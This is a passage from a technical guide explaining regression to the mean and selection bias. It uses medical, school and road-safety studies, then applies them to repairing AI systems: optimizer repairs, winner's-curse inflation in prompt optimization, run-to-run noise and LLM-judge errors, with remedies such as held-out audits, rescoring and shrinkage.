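The share of treated patients with a hospital stay was 38 points lower in the six months after enrollment than in the six months before, but it fell just as far in the control group. Without that comparison, the treatment would have looked very successful. The enrollment rule practically guaranteed a fall, because patients qualified only if they had been in the hospital during the previous six months. The share therefore started at about 100% and could only go down. A team that collects failed cases is in the same position, because its pass rate on them starts at zero and can only rise.

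The size of the improvement also depended on the measure and the baseline. The average number of hospital stays in six months fell from 1.72 to 1.52 in the treated group and from 1.78 to 1.54 in the control group, a much smaller drop than in the share of patients with any stay. Compared with the period 12 to 18 months before enrollment, the share of treated patients with a stay rose by 29 percentage points. Admissions in both groups had climbed steeply just before enrollment, which is how the program found the patients.

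The trial doesn't show that such patients can't be helped. It was too small to detect a modest benefit, and the control patients may have received other help, since Camden was running a campaign at the time to get patients to a doctor soon after discharge. Only 28% of patients in the program got both a home visit and a medical appointment as soon as the program intended. In *Hospital Readmissions by Variation in Engagement in the Health Care Hotspotting Trial*, Yang, Wiest and colleagues (2023), some of whom work for the Coalition, found fewer readmissions among patients who took part more. But the trial didn't randomly assign how much patients took part. Patients without a home or a telephone were harder to reach, and they may also have been more likely to return to the hospital regardless of the program.

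### Chilean schools on either side of a cutoff

Chile's 900 Schools Program gave extra resources to schools whose average test scores fell below a cutoff. In *The Central Role of Noise in Evaluating Interventions That Use Test Scores*, Chay, McEwan and Urquiola (2005) showed that noise in those averages makes the usual evaluation methods overstate the effects of such a program.

An invented example shows how large the overstatement can be. Suppose schools average 50 points, the reliability of a school's score is 0.6, and the schools that score below 40, a sixth of the total, enter a program with an average of 35. Without the program, their expected average the next time would be 41, because 40% of their shortfall was bad luck. If the program adds 2 points, they average 43, and a before-and-after comparison would put the program's effect at 8 points.

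Using the other schools as a comparison group makes the estimate worse. Those schools averaged 53, partly through good luck, so we would expect them to slip to 51.8. The gap between the two groups therefore shrinks by 9.2 points, more than four times the program's true effect. An untreated group corrects for regression to the mean only if its past luck was similar to the treated group's.

Schools close to the cutoff meet that condition. With no program, a school that scored 39.9 would be expected to score 43.9 the next time, and one that scored 40.1 would be expected to score 44.1. They have had nearly the same luck, but only the lower-scoring school enters the program. If schools just below the cutoff then average 45.9 while those just above it average 44.1, the program is the likely reason. Economists call this a regression-discontinuity design. (The "regression" in the name refers to fitting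 a line to data, not to regression to the mean.)

With this design, Chay and colleagues concluded that the Chilean program had significantly raised test scores. Much of the apparent gain was noise, however, so the effect was much smaller than most people believed.

The method measures the effect only near the cutoff, on the least bad of the treated cases. If a program helps the very weakest schools more or less than it helps those near the cutoff, a jump at the cutoff won't show the difference.

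### Dangerous intersections in Flanders

Road engineers call a place with unusually many crashes a black spot. The government of Flanders, in Belgium, used crash records from 1997 to 1999 to pick about 800 of them for redesign. A site needed at least three injury crashes and a severity score of 15, with one point for each slight injury, three for each serious injury and five for each death. Construction began several years later, so the sites had time to improve on their own.

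In *The Magnitude of the Regression to the Mean Effect in Traffic Crashes*, De Pauw, Daniels and colleagues compared crash counts in the selection years with those in 2000 to 2002, before any work had started. Injury crashes fell by 13% at 169 of the sites with the most injury crashes, and severe crashes fell by 36% at 143 sites with at least three severe crashes.

Some of this reflected a general decline in crashes across Flanders. After allowing for that, injury crashes still fell by 5% to 9% and severe crashes by 21% to 24%, depending on the comparison group. De Pauw and colleagues attribute the remaining fall to regression to the mean, although the 5% figure was just short of statistical significance. Severe crashes probably regressed more because they are rarer, so chance has more effect on a site's count. The sites regressed even with three years of records in each of the two periods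 compared, which an earlier study had concluded was enough to make regression negligible.

In *Redesigning Black Spots in Traffic*, De Pauw, Daniels and colleagues evaluated 134 intersections rebuilt between 2004 and 2007. Many received traffic lights that protect left turns, and others got roundabouts, traffic islands or better cycle paths. The researchers started their baseline in 2000, leaving out the 1997 to 1999 records that had put the sites on the list. Their main comparison group was 211 black-spot intersections still waiting for redesign. To correct further for luck, they adjusted each site's count towards the number expected from its traffic.

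Injury crashes at the redesigned intersections fell by 24% relative to the waiting sites and by 27% relative to all of Flanders. Severe crashes fell by 40% and 52%, respectively. The raw figures count injured people instead of crashes. Added up across six kinds of road user, yearly injuries per site fell by 46% at the redesigned intersections (from 3.18 to 1.71) and by 17% at the waiting ones (from 3.09 to 2.58). The untreated sites therefore improved less than half as much as the redesigned ones.

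The government didn't choose at random which sites to rebuild first, so the two groups may have differed in ways the evaluation missed. Crashes may also have moved elsewhere. Elvik (1997) reviewed earlier black-spot studies and found that those accounting for more alternative explanations reported smaller benefits. Studies that allowed for both regression and the migration of accidents to neighboring sites found no net reduction. The Flemish evaluation counted only crashes within 100 meters of each site, so it would have missed any that moved to an intersection half a kilometer away. There is good evidence that the redesigned intersections became safer, but weaker evidence that crashes fell as much across the road network.

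The choice of sites also limited the benefit. Flanders ranked them by crashes and injuries without considering traffic, so some intersections probably made the list only because they were busy. Redesign reduced injury crashes by 37% at the sites with the least traffic on the main road, but by only 14% at those with the most, which could have been chance. A team that ranks topics by their number of failed conversations will put its most popular topics near the top, even if the assistant handles them fairly well.

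### Why a before-and-after comparison isn't enough

A before-and-after comparison combines the effect of the treatment, regression to the mean and anything else that changed in the meantime. The treated cases improved a great deal in both Camden and Flanders. The untreated patients in Camden improved just as much, while the untreated intersections in Flanders improved much less. Researchers could not have found this difference by studying only the treated cases.

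Even a harmful treatment can seem to work. In the earlier example of 1,000 cases, the worst 20 were expected to score 1.71 points lower on a second scoring with no change to the system. A fix that made those cases half a point worse would still appear to improve them by 1.21 points.

For the same reason, regression to the mean is no evidence that a treatment failed. It occurs whether or not the treatment works, and any real effect adds to it. If the scores of those 20 cases fell by 2.5 points, regression would explain 1.71 of them and the fix might explain the other 0.79. Dismissing an improvement as mere regression requires a comparison group, just as calling it a success does.

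### What is different about repairing an AI system

Road safety researchers have proposed delaying treatment after choosing the sites and using the crashes during the delay as the baseline, because those crashes didn't affect which sites were chosen. De Pauw and colleagues note that governments may resist this because it leaves dangerous intersections untreated for years. An AI team can get the same kind of baseline much more easily by rerunning its worst cases and scoring the new outputs before it changes anything, often within hours and without exposing users to further harm.

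Unlike doctors, developers can also compare a treated case with the same case left untreated. They keep a copy of the old system and run both versions on the same inputs, so they don't need to find a similar group or account for its differences. But they have to run the old version again too. If they compare the new version's scores with the scores that put the cases on the list, bad luck lowers only the old scores, as in an ordinary before-and-after comparison.

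Other cases are harder to use as the untreated group when the fix is to an AI assistant. A nurse who visits one patient in Camden probably has little effect on the rest, whereas a new sentence in a system prompt can change the assistant's behavior in every conversation. Suppose a fix lowers true severity by 2 points on each of the 20 selected cases but raises it by 0.1 on each of the other 980. The fix removes 40 points of severity and adds 98, yet a comparison between the two groups would show a benefit of 2.1 points per case, because the damage to the "untreated" cases makes the treated ones look better. If the fix had helped the other cases instead, the comparison would have understated its benefit.

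This resembles the migration of accidents, except that road engineers have some idea of where to look for displaced crashes, while a prompt edit about delivery dates could affect replies about refunds or passwords. The same problem undermines the method used in Chile. If a team repairs its worst 20 cases, the cutoff falls between the 20th and the 21st, but a change to the whole system applies to cases on both sides, so there may be no jump at the cutoff to measure. Untreated cases are a fair comparison only when the fix doesn't affect them, as when the team adds an instruction that the software loads only for some conversations.

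The noise in these studies also differs from evaluator error. The hospital stays and crashes really happened, like the misses in Deming's funnel experiment, so they correspond to an AI system's variation from run to run. The Camden and Flemish results therefore support discounting the worst scores for luck, but they can't show whether the most extreme scores come from evaluator malfunctions. A control group wouldn't reveal a faulty evaluator either, because the evaluator would apply the same mistaken standard to both versions.

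Small samples remain a problem even with a perfect control. With 800 patients, the Camden trial could reliably detect only a fall of at least about 10 points in the readmission rate. If an AI team runs two versions once each on 20 cases, and both have a true pass rate of about half, their measured pass rates could easily differ by 30 points by chance. Running each version 40 times on each case would cut that margin to about 5 points. Such repetition is practical for many AI systems, though impossible with patients, but it would make the estimate of the fix's effect more precise only for those 20 cases.

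## Whether repairs to AI systems hold on new runs and new cases

The run that prompted a repair can't show whether the repair worked. The same failure may return the next time the system runs, and the change may break cases that used to pass. Automated optimizers provide unusually good records of both problems because they make many repairs and rerun the system after each one.

### Few repairs fix their targets

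Wang and colleagues had one language model, the optimizer, repair a coding agent built on another. The optimizer couldn't retrain the agent's model, but it could edit the agent's harness, meaning the prompts, tools and control code around the model. In each of six rounds, it read the agent's failed attempts at real software issues and edited the harness. For each edit, it predicted which failing training tasks the edit would fix. Only about one in ten of those tasks passed in the next training run.

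In some runs, the optimizer could test a draft before submitting it. The draft fixed a failing task it targeted in only 17 of 170 such tests. In 112 tests, it passed none of the tasks, and in 30 it passed only tasks the agent could already solve, which the optimizer had included to check for breakage. The other 11 tests were inconclusive.

The few confirmed repairs held up well. Some of the successful drafts went into use unchanged, and all five tasks they had fixed passed again in the next training run. So did 11 of the 12 tasks used to check for breakage. But five tasks is a small sample, and even if such repairs held only 55% of the time, all five would pass about one time in 20.

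After each round, Wang and colleagues also ran the agent on 50 validation tasks whose content the optimizer never saw. Half of the changes in outcome disappeared when they reran the task. Counting only changes that recurred, the edits fixed 148 tasks and broke 134 over 18 runs of the optimizer, a net gain of 14, or less than one task per run. If each recurring change were equally likely to be a fix or a breakage, an imbalance at least that large would occur roughly 40% of the time.

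Some of the recurring changes were probably luck too, because a single rerun can't rule out chance. If the agent solves a task half the time, an edit that has no effect on that task will still appear in the log as a confirmed fix or breakage one time in four.

### Gains and losses in an unchanged model

A team can find out how many changes to expect from noise alone by evaluating the same system twice. In *Phantom Gains*, Xu, Yan and colleagues (2026) tested a small open model, Qwen3-8B, twice on the same 200 maths problems without training it in between, using a temperature of zero and one answer per problem. On the second run, the model failed 9 problems it had solved the first time and solved 6 it had failed. Anyone who thought the model had been repaired between the runs would have concluded that the repair did more harm than good.

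Most of this variation came from the way servers process requests in batches. With 64 requests in progress at once, 16 of the 200 verdicts changed between two passes, compared with 4 when requests ran one at a time. Xu and colleagues had more success with a different measure. They drew 128 answers per problem and recorded a change only if the share of correct answers moved clearly from one side of 50% to the other. By this measure, the unchanged model went from mostly right to mostly wrong on one problem, and no problem moved the other way.

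Their test on AIME, a difficult mathematics competition, is closer to worst-first selection. They took the 25 problems that the model had failed on all 128 attempts and gave the same model another 128 attempts at each. It solved 7 of the 25 at least once. A team that had made a repair that did nothing between the two rounds could have claimed to fix 28% of the problems the model had always failed.

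Each of those seven problems had exactly one correct answer in 128, so a rule requiring at least two excluded them all. But the rule was chosen from that comparison, and it worked less well on others. When Xu and colleagues compared 11 separate evaluations of the untrained model with one another, an average of 5.8% of the problems with no correct answers in one evaluation had at least two in another. Requiring five correct answers reduced the figure to 0.3%.

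Some changes were still larger than noise would explain. Training the model on answers from a stronger one improved its results on 8 to 11 of the 22 problems it had almost never solved, while three ways of training it on its own answers improved its results on at most two. After self-training, the model also no longer solved 88 to 106 problems it had previously solved in a separate set of 1,163 of medium difficulty, compared with about 8 expected from noise.

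### Why rereading a failed run isn't enough

Repairs often fail because the optimizer misidentified the cause of the original failure. Wang and colleagues prove that when the available evidence fits two causes, rereading that evidence cannot remove the risk of choosing the wrong repair.

Suppose a tool call failed either because of a timeout or because the agent supplied the wrong arguments, and each cause needs a different repair. Let λ be the probability of a timeout before anyone looks at the evidence. Let β measure how much the evidence under the two causes overlaps, from 0 if it always settles the question to 1 if it is equally likely under both. The probability of choosing the wrong repair is then at least

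λ(1 − λ)β²

Each possible piece of evidence has a probability under each of the two causes. Multiplying those two probabilities and taking the square root gives one term per piece of evidence, and β is the sum of these terms. For example, if the log points to a timeout in 80% of timeouts and 20% of argument errors, and otherwise points to the arguments, then β = √(0.8 × 0.2) + √(0.2 × 0.8) = 0.8. If the two causes are equally common, the floor is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.8² = 16%.

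The floor is a lower bound, so the actual minimum error can be higher. Here the best policy is to believe the log, which is wrong 20% of the time. A more careful reader or a second model can't do better from the same log, but running a draft repair can lower the error because it produces new evidence. If the timeout repair passes 90% of the time when the cause is a timeout and 10% of the time when it isn't, one run cuts the error to 10%.

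Wang and colleagues also tested how well a language model could diagnose failures by reading. They inserted a single fault into successful runs and collected 1,354 cases in which the fault made the agent fail. The model's suggestions included the right kind of fault in 98.7% of cases, but it ranked that kind first in only 62% and identified the exact step in 37%.

The theorem covers only causes that call for a repair. If a faulty test marked a correct run as a failure, no repair is needed, but replaying the run through the same test, as one of VERSE's tools does, won't reveal this.

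To find faulty tests, Wang and colleagues checked whether each task's official solution passed, and dropped 2 of 110 tasks from one test set and 4 of 111 from another. This check catches a test that rejects everything, but not one that accepts only the official solution. OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified found many tests that were too narrow in this way.

### Why test accuracy still rose

Before any repairs, the coding agent solved 34.0% of the 108 Python tasks in the final test. After repairs by four published optimizers working without VERSE, it solved an average of 33.9%, with results ranging from 29.6% to 39.2% depending on the optimizer. With the full version of VERSE, which also lets the optimizer revise its own procedures, the average was 37.0% and the best result was 42.3%.

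The improvement also carried over to 107 newer tasks in five programming languages. The unrepaired agent solved 27.4% of them, while the four optimizers averaged 27.9% without VERSE and 34.0% with it.

These gains are compatible with the nearly equal numbers of fixes and breakages in the logs. The logs include optimizers that didn't use VERSE. They also include edits that didn't reach the final version, because the optimizer finished by choosing the best version from any round. A few good repairs can also matter more than many failed ones. In one experiment, a model was losing its code changes to quoting errors in shell commands. A harness with a separate editing tool turned eight failed tasks into passes, and all eight had originally failed because of quoting errors.

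Agents repaired with the full version of VERSE beat those repaired without it in all 16 comparisons, but this is weak evidence because the comparisons come from only four pairs of optimization runs. If VERSE made no difference, all four pairs would still favor it one time in 16. Small differences also mean little, because the unrepaired agent scored 34.0%, 32.7% and 31.8% on three occasions. A replication with other models is more convincing. Over three runs each, VERSE averaged 32.8% and the four optimizers alone averaged between 28.4% and 30.6%, while the unrepaired agent scored 28.7%.

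It's also unclear how much of the gain came from testing drafts. When Wang and colleagues removed the testing tools from one version of VERSE, accuracy barely changed, from 38.0% to 37.7%. With the other models, it fell from 32.7% to 30.6%.

The choice of test tasks probably matters. One optimizer tested its drafts only on tasks that the agent was failing, so its tests couldn't show whether a draft broke tasks that the agent already passed. Its agent ended at 34.6%, compared with 39.2% for the same optimizer without VERSE. Optimizers that could revise their own procedures learned to include tasks that already passed, and did so in 34 of 81 draft tests, compared with 2 of 89 for the other optimizers.

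### New kinds of task and new models

Repairs that helped with new issues in new programming languages often failed when the type of task changed. Wang and colleagues tested ten harnesses that optimizers had developed on software issues on the command-line tasks of Terminal-Bench. All ten scored below the unrepaired agent's 37.1%, and the worst scored 27.0%. One or two further rounds of repair brought them back to about the unrepaired agent's score.

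Changing the model had a similar effect. Averaged over ten harnesses, the benefit almost disappeared when a different model did the work. The editing tool was the main exception, probably because many models make quoting errors, whereas most of the other repairs corrected one model's habits. A team that upgrades its model may therefore need to retest its prompt patches, since some may have become useless or harmful.

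### How far the best-looking fix overstates its gain

Optimizers usually draft several repairs and keep the one that scores best, which adds a second selection step. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (Hu and Tang, 2026) works out how much this step inflates the apparent gain.

In their main experiments, a model sees its current prompt and four cases it got wrong, and writes four new versions of the prompt. The experimenters score each version on the same set of selection cases. They follow a "greedy" rule, keeping the best version if it outscores the current prompt by any amount, and then repeat the process.

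The measured gains of the four rewrites differ partly because some rewrites are better and partly because of chance. Let σ be the standard deviation of the measured gains, and let r be the share of their variance that comes from real differences, which is the reliability of a severity score applied to fixes instead of failures. Let κ be the average value of the highest of K draws from a standard bell curve, where K is the number of rewrites. It is 1.03 for four rewrites and 1.77 for sixteen.

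On average, the best-looking rewrite scores κσ above the mean of the group. Only a share r of that lead is real, so if the selection cases are fresh and nobody has yet decided whether to accept the rewrite, its gain is overstated by

(1 − r)κσ

Suppose the true gains of the rewrites have a standard deviation of 7 points, and the chance error with 16 selection cases is also 7 points. Then r = 0.5 and σ = 9.9. The best of four rewrites appears to be 10.2 points better than the average rewrite but is actually 5.1 points better. With 256 cases, the chance error is a quarter as large, and the best rewrite appears to be 7.4 points better and is actually 7.0 points better. The larger set therefore reduces the overstatement and finds a better prompt.

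Accepting only rewrites that appear to help makes the overstatement worse when most rewrites are harmful. Suppose a rewrite lowers accuracy by 7 points and the chance error is again 7 points. The rewrite needs more than 7 points of luck to look like an improvement, which happens about 16% of the time. In those cases luck adds 10.7 points on average, so the team measures an average gain of 3.7 points from a rewrite that lowers accuracy by 7.

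Harmful rewrites were common. In some of their runs, Hu and Tang scored every rewrite on 600 held-out cases. The first rewrite of a one-sentence prompt often improved it. After that, only 4% to 39% of rewrites were better than the prompt they would replace, depending on the model and task.

The formula and its extension to accepted rewrites predicted the average overstatement well. For rewrites that the loop accepted in the first round based on 16 cases, the predicted overstatement was 9.0 points and the observed overstatement was 9.1. In individual settings, though, the prediction was off by as much as six points.

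### What happened over whole runs

Hu and Tang wrote down their hypotheses and design before starting the main study. The study covered three tasks: sorting questions into 50 types (TREC), sorting bank customers' messages into 77 types (Banking77) and solving school maths problems (GSM8K). They used two sizes of the same model and ran each tested combination of task, model and acceptance rule eight times. The failures shown to the model came from a separate pool, so changing the number of selection cases didn't change what the model could learn from. The analysis script is dated ten minutes after the study started, when 16 of the 336 runs had finished.

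The table gives the results under the greedy rule after 20 rounds. The excess is the final prompt's score on the selection cases minus its accuracy on the 600 held-out cases.

| Task and model size | Excess, 16 cases | Excess, 256 cases | Held-out gain, 16 cases | Held-out gain, 256 cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TREC, 1.5 billion parameters | 17.3 | 1.4 | 13.7 | 24.2 |
| TREC, 7 billion | 16.6 | 1.3 | 14.0 | 20.4 |
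| Banking77, 1.5 billion | 13.2 | 2.7 | −0.6 | −0.5 |
| GSM8K, 1.5 billion | 19.6 | 4.9 | 1.5 | 3.1 |

The final score was 13 to 20 points too high with 16 selection cases and 1 to 5 points too high with 256. The reduction in this error was statistically significant in every row except Banking77, where it narrowly missed significance.

Hu and Tang had also expected a larger selection set to produce better prompts. It did on TREC, but on GSM8K the difference was too small to distinguish from chance. Based on earlier runs, they predicted that greedy selection with 16 cases would make the Banking77 prompt worse. It ended only 0.6 points below the starting prompt, which could easily be chance, even though its score on the selection cases had risen by 12.5 points.

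A large excess can therefore accompany real improvement, no improvement or a slight decline. On TREC, a team using 16 cases would have correctly concluded that its prompt was better but overestimated the improvement. On Banking77, an equally encouraging score would not have been evidence of any improvement.

### Prompt optimizers and competent starting points

Hu and Tang found the same problem in GEPA, which proposes prompts using the steps and scores of sampled cases, then chooses among them by validation score. With 16 validation cases and a budget of 1,000 scored answers, GEPA's validation score on TREC rose by 38.8 points, while accuracy on held-out cases rose by 19.2. On Banking77 the gains were 18.8 and 1.2 points. On GSM8K the validation score rose by 6.2 points, while held-out accuracy fell by 0.9. With 256 validation cases, the two measures differed by no more than three points.

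These results show that when the validation set is small, the score GEPA uses to choose a prompt is a poor estimate of how much the prompt has improved. They don't undermine the gains in GEPA's own paper, which come from separate test cases.

However, GEPA didn't produce better prompts with more validation cases. With 16 cases instead of 256, scoring each attempt used less of the budget, so GEPA could make about ten times as many attempts at improvement. The extra search seems to have made up for the less accurate choices. MIPROv2, another prompt optimizer, chose from nearly the same pool of prompts with either validation set, and the larger set raised its held-out gain on TREC from 5.8 to 11.4 points.

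Most teams repair a system that already works reasonably well, so the results from competent prompts may be more relevant than those from one-sentence ones. Hu and Tang restarted the greedy loop with Qwen3.5-4B, a newer model, from a prompt that an earlier run had produced. With 16 selection cases, the apparent gains were 14.8 points on TREC and 11.7 on Banking77. The held-out results were a loss of 1.5 points and a gain of 0.2, both compatible with no change. With 256 cases, the apparent gains were 6.0 and 3.6, and the held-out gains were 4.6 and 2.0. (They added half of these runs after seeing the results of the others.)

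GEPA did slightly better from a competent start, but its validation scores were even more misleading. With 16 cases, the apparent gain was 25 points on each task, but the held-out gains were only 1.6 points on TREC and 4.1 on Banking77. Once the easy improvements have been made, gains selected on a small set of cases are mostly luck.

### Stricter rules for accepting a fix

If noisy scores let bad fixes through, an obvious response is to demand stronger evidence before accepting one. Hu and Tang tried three stricter rules:

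- **Significance test.** Accept the best rewrite only if it beats the current prompt by a statistically significant margin.
- **Select, then confirm.** Choose the best rewrite on half the cases and accept it only if it also beats the current prompt on the other half.
- **Discounted gain.** Use earlier runs to estimate how good rewrites usually are, shrink the measured gain accordingly, and accept the rewrite only if the result is still positive.

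None of the alternatives reliably beat greedy acceptance over whole runs. With 16 cases, runs that used discounted gains ended 2.1 points lower on average than greedy runs (95% confidence interval from 4.3 points lower to 0.1 points higher). Runs that used a confirmation half ended 1.6 points lower, which could be due to chance.

The significance test prevented especially large gains on TREC. To pass it with 16 cases, a rewrite must win at least five cases and lose none, or win more if it loses any, so its apparent gain must be at least 31 points. In eight runs with the smaller model, the test accepted only 2 rewrites, while the greedy rule accepted 22. The test rejected nearly all the harmful rewrites but also most of the good ones, and held-out accuracy rose by 6.3 points, compared with 13.7 under the greedy rule.

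The stricter rules had looked better in a simpler experiment, where each decision used fresh cases and did not depend on earlier decisions. With 16 cases, the average greedy decision lowered accuracy by about half a point. Discounting the gain improved the average decision by 0.8 points, mainly because it accepted a rewrite in 8% of decisions instead of 44%. Of the rewrites it accepted, 59% were harmful, close to the 58% under the greedy rule.

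This advantage vanished in whole runs, possibly because greedy acceptance becomes stricter by itself. After a lucky prompt wins, its inflated score on the reused cases becomes the score to beat. If a prompt's true accuracy is 60% but it scores 75% on the selection cases, a rewrite with a true accuracy of 65% will be rejected unless it is lucky too. Hu and Tang call this lock-in. It keeps bad rewrites from replacing a good prompt, but may also block better rewrites when the current prompt was lucky.

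Their data fit this explanation but don't prove it. With 16 cases, the measured gains of rewrites that replaced an already selected prompt were 5.2 points too high, about half the error that the formula for fresh cases suggests. Drawing new selection cases every round would prevent lock-in, but in the one setting where they tried it, the loop accepted twice as many rewrites and ended with a smaller gain. That comparison had only three runs per method.

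Stricter acceptance isn't a reliable substitute for more cases. Its value depends on how many good repairs are available. On Banking77, the small model found almost no good repairs, so the significance test lost nothing by rejecting them all. The study was large enough to detect an average improvement of about three points over greedy acceptance, but not one point, so it couldn't rule out a small benefit.

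### Measuring the gain on 64 unused cases

Measuring how much the system has improved is easier than choosing better fixes. Hu and Tang scored the starting prompt and the current prompt on 64 cases that were not used for selection. This took 128 scored answers, a tenth of the 1,280 that a run with 16 selection cases uses to compare rewrites.

In runs with 16 selection cases, the apparent gain was 10.8 points above the true gain on average, and its typical error was 15.5 points. The 64-case audit was right on average, with a typical error of 5.7 points. Typical error here is the root mean square, which gives large misses extra weight.

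The error is still large compared with the average true gain of 6.2 points. A team can use the audit to recognize that an apparent gain of 25 points is mostly imaginary, but not to reliably distinguish a gain of 3 points from none. Hu and Tang estimate that making that distinction would require a few hundred cases.

Statistical correction without new cases was less accurate. Discounting each accepted gain by the reliability estimated from the run itself removed most of the average bias, but the typical error was still 10.7 points. The discount was too large on TREC, where the first gains were real, and too small on the other tasks. The discount corrects for luck that makes one rewrite look better than the others, but not for luck that all the rewrites share because they build on the same lucky prompt.

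### When the evaluator favors the wrong fix

In Hu and Tang's experiments, software scored each answer by comparing it with a fixed label or number, so there were no LLM judge errors. The inflated gains therefore came mainly from having few selection cases. Teams that use an LLM judge have to deal with both its errors and the small number of cases.

Random judge errors would make the choice among fixes noisier. In the earlier example, the chance error with 16 cases was 7 points. If a judge also reversed one verdict in ten at random, the error would rise to about 9 points, and the real differences between fixes would look a fifth smaller. Using more cases to choose the fix would help, as would the 64-case audit, because random errors partly cancel across cases.

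Held-out cases can show whether a gain in the score will last, but not whether the score measures the right thing, because repeatable errors don't cancel out. Suppose a judge wrongly fails 12% of an assistant's replies because they are short. A fix that makes every reply longer cuts those false failures to 2%, so the pass rate rises by 10 points even if the replies are no better. It rises on the selection cases, on 64 unused ones and on every later run, because the error after the fix (E′ in the earlier equation) is lower than the error before it (E) on old and new cases alike.

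Xu and colleagues ran into the opposite problem, an evaluator that penalized a real improvement. They had capped answers at a fixed length, and training changed the models' writing style. Under that limit, the most effective kind of training in their study, learning from the stronger model, appeared to be the most destructive. They caught the mistake by recording how many answers the limit cut off after each round of training. A larger set of problems wouldn't have revealed it, because the same limit would have applied to every one.

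## Which corrections work and what they cost

A team can correct for luck fairly cheaply by scoring an output again or running the system again. Correcting an evaluator that makes the same mistake every time costs more, because the team needs evidence from outside that evaluator, which usually means paying someone to read the outputs.

### Scoring the selected cases again

The simplest correction is to rescore the selected cases and ignore the scores used to select them. In the earlier example of 1,000 cases, rescoring would bring the average of the worst 20 down from 3.42 points above the mean to its true value of 1.71. This takes only 20 more judgments, but it doesn't improve the choice of cases to repair.

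For any single case, the second score is as noisy as the first, so the best estimate of severity uses both. Suppose a case scores 4 points above average and then 1 point above, and the reliability of one score is 0.5. The mean of the two scores is 2.5 points above average and has a reliability of 0.67, so the expected severity is about 1.7 points above average. A team that looked only at the second score might drop the case too soon.

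A majority vote on a pass/fail verdict can require many repeated judgments. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), it took 11 judgments on average to have a 95% chance of matching the majority verdict from 50 judgments. Even then, the vote only recovers the judge's usual verdict, which may be wrong.

### Averaging several scores

Averaging gives the team a better list as well as a better estimate. If each of m scores has its own independent error, the error variance of their average is 1/m as large, while the variance of true severity stays the same. The reliability of the average is therefore

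mr / (1 + (m − 1)r)

At r = 0.5, averaging two scores per case gives a reliability of 0.67, and averaging four gives 0.8. In the 1,000-case example, the 20 cases with the worst scores would have an average true severity 1.71 points above the mean if each case were scored once, and 2.16 points above it if four scores were averaged. With a perfect evaluator, the figure would be 2.42.

Scoring every case four times instead of once takes 3,000 extra judgments. Scoring every case once and then scoring only the worst 100 three more times takes 300. In the bell-shaped model, this shorter plan finds 16 or 17 of the 20 cases that the full plan would select. It misses the others because their first score was too lenient to put them in the worst 100.

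### Shrinking each score by its own reliability

Shrinkage moves each score towards the average, removing the part of the gap that is probably luck. The method is called empirical Bayes when the team estimates the average and the reliability from its own data. To do this, it can score a random sample of cases twice and use the correlation between the two rounds as the reliability, r. The sample shouldn't come from the worst cases, because their true severities vary less and the correlation would be too low.

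Shrinkage improves the order of the list only when some scores are noisier than others, as with the complaints and delivery questions discussed earlier. Topic averages are another example. Suppose the true averages of topics have a standard deviation of 0.5 points, and scores within a topic have a standard deviation of 2. The reliability of an average of n conversations is then

0.25 / (0.25 + 4/n)

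The multiplier for a topic's observed excess is 0.2 with 4 conversations and 0.86 with 100. If the topic with 4 conversations averages 2 points above the rest, its expected excess is 0.4 points. A topic with 100 conversations that averages only 1 point above the rest has an expected excess of 0.86 points, so it should come first.

Shrinkage takes almost no computation once the team has the second round of scores. But applying a single discount to each group assumes that errors are roughly bell-shaped, so the rare cases where the evaluator malfunctioned badly would stay at the top of the list.

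### Why these methods miss repeatable error

Let B be the part of the evaluator's error that recurs whenever it scores the same output, and e the part that changes. A score is then

S = D + B + e

Rescoring and averaging reduce only e. With enough scores, the average approaches D + B, but the scores can't show how much of that sum is D, the true severity. Shrinkage has the same problem, because the correlation between two rounds doesn't separate B from D.

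The table uses the example in which half the error variance is repeatable. The last column gives the reliability a team would calculate if it used the correlation between two rounds, 0.75, as r.

| Scores averaged | Reliability if all error is random | Reliability if half is repeatable | What the team would calculate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 0.67 | 0.57 | 0.86 |
| 4 | 0.80 | 0.62 | 0.92 |
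| 16 | 0.94 | 0.65 | 0.98 |

With half the error repeatable, reliability can never exceed 0.67, although the team's own calculation approaches 1.

*LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026) found this pattern when 12 LLM judges scored 2,377 student essays at least three times each. One or two scores per essay were enough for a self-consistency of 0.8, where 1 is perfect. But on three of four sets of English essays, the averaged scores were still less accurate than those of a second trained human. On a set of Portuguese essays marked from 0 to 1,000, the harshest and most lenient judges differed by 219 points on average.

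A panel of different judges can average out biases that differ between them, as *CyclicJudge* (2026) notes, but not biases they share. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, the three LLM judges repeated most of another model's confident errors.

### Having someone else judge the extreme cases

An independent reviewer can catch repeatable errors if the reviewer has the full record but can't see the scores or which cases the evaluator flagged. Mixing in some ordinary cases helps, because a reviewer who expects every case to be a failure will probably find more failures. Sometimes software can do the check instead. For example, a query to the shipping database can settle whether a card went to the right address.

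Liu and colleagues, who audited the database-query judge, tested a way to reduce how much people have to read. Three strong LLM judges assessed each query, and a person decided only when they disagreed, which happened in about 10% of cases. Agreement with the human labels, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.73 when a majority vote settled every case and 0.79 on the cases where the judges were unanimous. The second figure was higher because it left out the hard cases. Adding a weak judge to a strong one lowered agreement with the human labels, since the strong judge was right in 142 of the 154 cases where the two disagreed. A team that uses this method should still read some of the unanimous failures, because the judges may all make the same mistake.

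Human scores can also correct a judge that is too harsh or too lenient overall. Sunkavalli estimates that 30 to 100 human-scored essays are enough to remove most of the error that this correction can fix. At the cut-off where the judges did worst, the correction reduced the share of essays wrongly failed from 56% to 10%. It didn't resolve disagreements about particular essays. The correction shifts every score by the same amount, so it doesn't change the order of a worst-first list. It mainly helps teams that use a fixed cut-off or combine scores from several judges.

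When the model behind a judge changes, scoring the same items with the old and new versions can show whether the scores have shifted. All five version changes that Sunkavalli examined shifted the scores, by as much as 133 points out of 1,000. Scoring 20 essays with both versions was enough to detect four of the five shifts.

### Grouping failures by cause

When failures are grouped by cause, a team can read three out of ten and learn something about all ten. It can also test one repair on several cases, which is safer than editing a prompt after every isolated failure. Grouping reduces the influence of one-off errors, but evaluator faults recur too, so a large group may be evidence of a broken judge. On the database queries, for example, one mistake about valid codes caused two-thirds of the false flags.

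The groups can be unreliable. When Liu and colleagues sorted false flags into seven types, a second person's sorting agreed poorly with theirs (kappa 0.29). With only two types, agreement rose to a moderate 0.47. Broad groups that lead to different repairs are probably more useful than a long list of subtle categories.

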